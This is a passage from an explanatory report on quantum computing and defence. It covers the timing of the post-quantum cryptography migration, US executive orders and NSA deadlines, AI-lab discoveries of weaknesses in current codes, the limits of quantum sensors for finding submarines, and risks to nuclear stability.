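The NSA also warns of "trust now, exploit later". Computers use digital signatures to check that an order or a software update really comes from its supposed sender, and a quantum computer could forge these signatures. This threat begins only once such a machine exists, but a signature check built into a ship or satellite may stay there for decades.

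Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of when to start replacing codes. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to new codes, and *z* the years until a codebreaking machine exists. There is already a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose submarine designs have to stay secret for 20 years and the switch to quantum-resistant encryption takes five. A design sent on the last day before the switch is complete must stay secret until 25 years from now.

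| Machine arrives in | Does 20 + 5 exceed it? | How long the last unprotected design is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Yes | 15 years |
| 15 years | Yes | 10 years |
| 20 years | Yes | 5 years |
| 30 years | No | Not exposed |

The United States is therefore already late in protecting secrets of this kind, even at the far end of GAO's range of 10 to 20 years. If the machine arrives in 10 years, even an instant switch would leave designs from the past decade exposed if a rival had stored them. A patrol order that matters for three months passes the test easily, because three months plus five years for the switch is 5.25 years, which is less than 10.

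The test assumes a known arrival date, but the date is uncertain. It also leaves out whether anyone recorded the data or would use machine time on it. It is therefore better for deciding which systems to replace first than for measuring how much a country will lose.

### The American switch to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring and similar problems with math problems that no known quantum algorithm can solve efficiently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first standards in August 2024, and the algorithms they specify run on ordinary computers.

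On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology. Executive Order (EO) 14413 promotes American quantum computers, sensors and networks, while EO 14412 speeds up the switch to new encryption (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*). Alongside the orders, the Pentagon released its own quantum strategy, which sets deadlines for the new encryption. The Pentagon's chief information officer called the strategy "a first step" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon's quantum strategy ‘a first step’ in preparing for the future*).

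The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (EO 14412, 2026) requires agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by 31 December 2030 and digital signatures a year later. Protecting key exchange first makes sense because spies can collect encrypted data now to decrypt later, but cannot yet forge signatures. Officials must also propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would make contractors comply by the end of 2030.

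The 2030 and 2031 deadlines do not apply to national security systems, which include classified networks and systems that command troops or form part of weapons. The NSA oversees those separately. From 2027, new commercial equipment for them must be able to run quantum-resistant codes, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that can't. The NSA had previously expected to finish the transition by 2035. *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem* (Williams, 2026) says that defence agencies have just five years to comply with the order and that the work starts with spreading awareness. This suggests that many offices have barely begun.

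The order provides no money and depends on appropriations. In July 2024 the Biden White House estimated that converting civilian and other unclassified systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion. That is roughly $700 million a year, similar to what the Pentagon spends on quantum research. The estimate left out national security systems, and there appears to be no public figure for them. They may be expensive to convert because some of their chips have signature checks that software updates can't change, so the Pentagon would have to replace the hardware.

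### The weaknesses AI found in current codes

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) urged owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It cited both quantum computers and discoveries by AI companies that affected some codes now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them.

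The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public, but they moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) read the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that RSA-2048 had not been broken. Outsiders cannot check the work, but The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

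Until then, most planners had assumed that how long codes stayed safe depended on progress in quantum computers. Governments watched qubit counts and expected some years of warning. The *z* in Mosca's test now has to mean the time until anyone can break the code by any method. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a quantum computer will break a code within ten years and an independent 10 per cent chance that someone will find an ordinary mathematical attack in that time. The chance that the code fails is then 28 per cent. The mathematical attack comes with less warning, because finding one needs no special factory or refrigerator that a rival could notice.

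The new codes could have flaws too. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards central to the American switch. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company found no practical way to break the standards but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic says this research is unrelated to the weaknesses in the older codes.

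Waiting for perfect codes would be a mistake, because there is a known quantum attack on the old codes and none on the new ones. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the transition, which combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA also wants equipment with enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again. Such equipment costs more at first, but it protects against a wrong guess about which codes will last.

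### Navigation, radar and the search for submarines

An inertial navigation system calculates its position by adding up every acceleration since its last known location, so small errors grow quickly. If a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the calculated position will be about 180 m off after ten minutes (½ × 0.001 × 600²). With a sensor ten times as accurate, it would be off by about 18 m.

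Small errors in measuring rotation also matter over weeks under water, and a submarine may have to come near the surface to correct its position by satellite. Better quantum sensors would let it stay deep for longer, making it harder to find.

Quantum radar is much less promising. It would send out one of each pair of linked particles of light or radio energy, keep the other, and compare it with whatever came back. In theory, this improves signal strength by at most a factor of about four, and only for extremely weak signals. Radar range grows with the fourth root of signal strength, so a fourfold gain would add only about 41 per cent to the range, and an ordinary radar can match that by transmitting more power. This small gain is consistent with the Defense Science Board's dismissal of quantum radar. Neither kind of radar would find a deeply submerged submarine, because seawater absorbs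 radio waves within a short distance.

Magnetic sensors have a better chance of detecting submarines. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and patrol aircraft already carry instruments that can detect this from a few hundred metres. But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. If an existing instrument works at 500 m, one a thousand times as sensitive would reach 5 km at best, including the depth of water above the submarine.

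In ideal conditions, even a detection range of 5 km would be useful. An aircraft flying at 400 km/h could search a strip 10 km wide, or 4,000 square kilometres an hour. Twenty-five drones flying at that speed could cover a million square kilometres in ten hours. At 5 km, however, the submarine's signal would be a thousandth as strong as at 500 m, and magnetic noise from ocean waves, rocks on the seabed and natural changes in the Earth's field would mask it. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more of this noise. Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's removes some of it, but the difference the submarine makes between the two readings falls with the fourth power of distance.

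Submarines are harder to detect with gravity sensors. A submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so it adds almost no extra mass for a sensor to detect. Only the uneven distribution of weight inside the hull produces a signal, which also fades with the cube of the distance.

Quantum sensors are unlikely to expose submarines across the open ocean because their range is short. Sound travels much farther under water than the signals these sensors detect, so AI that picks out a faint engine noise from many microphones is probably a greater threat. Quantum sensors could still help in a narrow strait or outside a naval base, where a navy knows roughly where a submarine must pass.

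### Whether submarine-based nuclear forces are at risk

An attacker planning a disarming strike has to find every missile submarine at sea at about the same time. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, its chance of finding them all is about 3 per cent when five are at sea and 25 per cent when only two are. This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a breakthrough in detection might reveal all of them at once.

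China is more exposed because it has about six missile submarines to America's 14, and American analysts generally consider the Chinese submarines noisier. Chinese submarines heading for the open Pacific also have to pass through straits in the First Island Chain, where seabed sensors could help detect them. If the submarines stay close to home, Chinese aircraft and warships can keep away enemy forces with short-range sensors. Neither country's fleet appears to be at serious risk from any quantum sensor that armed forces have tested publicly.

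Codebreaking could also expose a submarine, for example by revealing maintenance schedules or supply orders that show when it will sail. Forging a launch order would be much harder. The details of nuclear command systems are secret, but American launch orders rely partly on sealed codes that officers already hold, and a quantum computer would have no data from which to calculate those codes.

### Whether a secret breakthrough could cause a crisis

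If one country secretly learned to read the other's military messages or track its submarines, it might believe it could win a war quickly. If the other country discovered this ability, it might put its nuclear forces on alert.

A country that breaks a code has a strong reason to keep that secret, because its rival will change the code as soon as it suspects anything. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States worked hard to hide that they were reading German messages. Codebreaking can also make agreement easier. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American negotiators read Japan's instructions to its delegates, learned that Japan would accept a smaller fleet, and held out until it did. But codebreaking also helped bring America into the First World War, after Britain gave Washington a decoded German telegram in 1917 that offered Mexico an alliance against the United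 States.

As with the hunt for land-based missiles, fear alone could cause a crisis. The December announcements provide limited evidence about this risk. They revealed serious weaknesses in codes now in use, and within a week the visible official response was advice to upgrade faster, with no reported change in nuclear alert levels. That is mildly reassuring, but a week is a short time, and the two countries were not in a military crisis.

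The companies told the US government before the news came out, so Beijing could also reasonably suspect that the NSA had used the interval to read Chinese messages, although there is no public evidence that it did.

A false rumour about submarines would be harder to deal with than one about codes. A government that doubts its codes can change keys, send couriers or install new software, but building quieter submarines may take a decade or more.

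Supporters of defensive spending reply that it lowers these risks for both sides. If American messages are safe, Washington has less reason to fear a Chinese quantum computer, and Beijing gains less from building one first. Better American codes do not help anyone destroy a Chinese missile, so they should not set off the usual security dilemma. NIST's standards are public, and EO 14412 instructs American officials to encourage other countries to adopt them. China can use them too, although in 2025 it began seeking algorithms for its own standards.

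This argument is convincing for codes, with some reservations. The side that finishes first could exploit the other's delay, and data already stolen stays exposed. Each government would also lose some of the intercepted messages that might reassure it about the other's intentions. The argument is weaker for sensors, because an instrument that keeps a submarine hidden can also measure the submarine's position more precisely at launch, which makes its missiles more accurate against the other side's silos.
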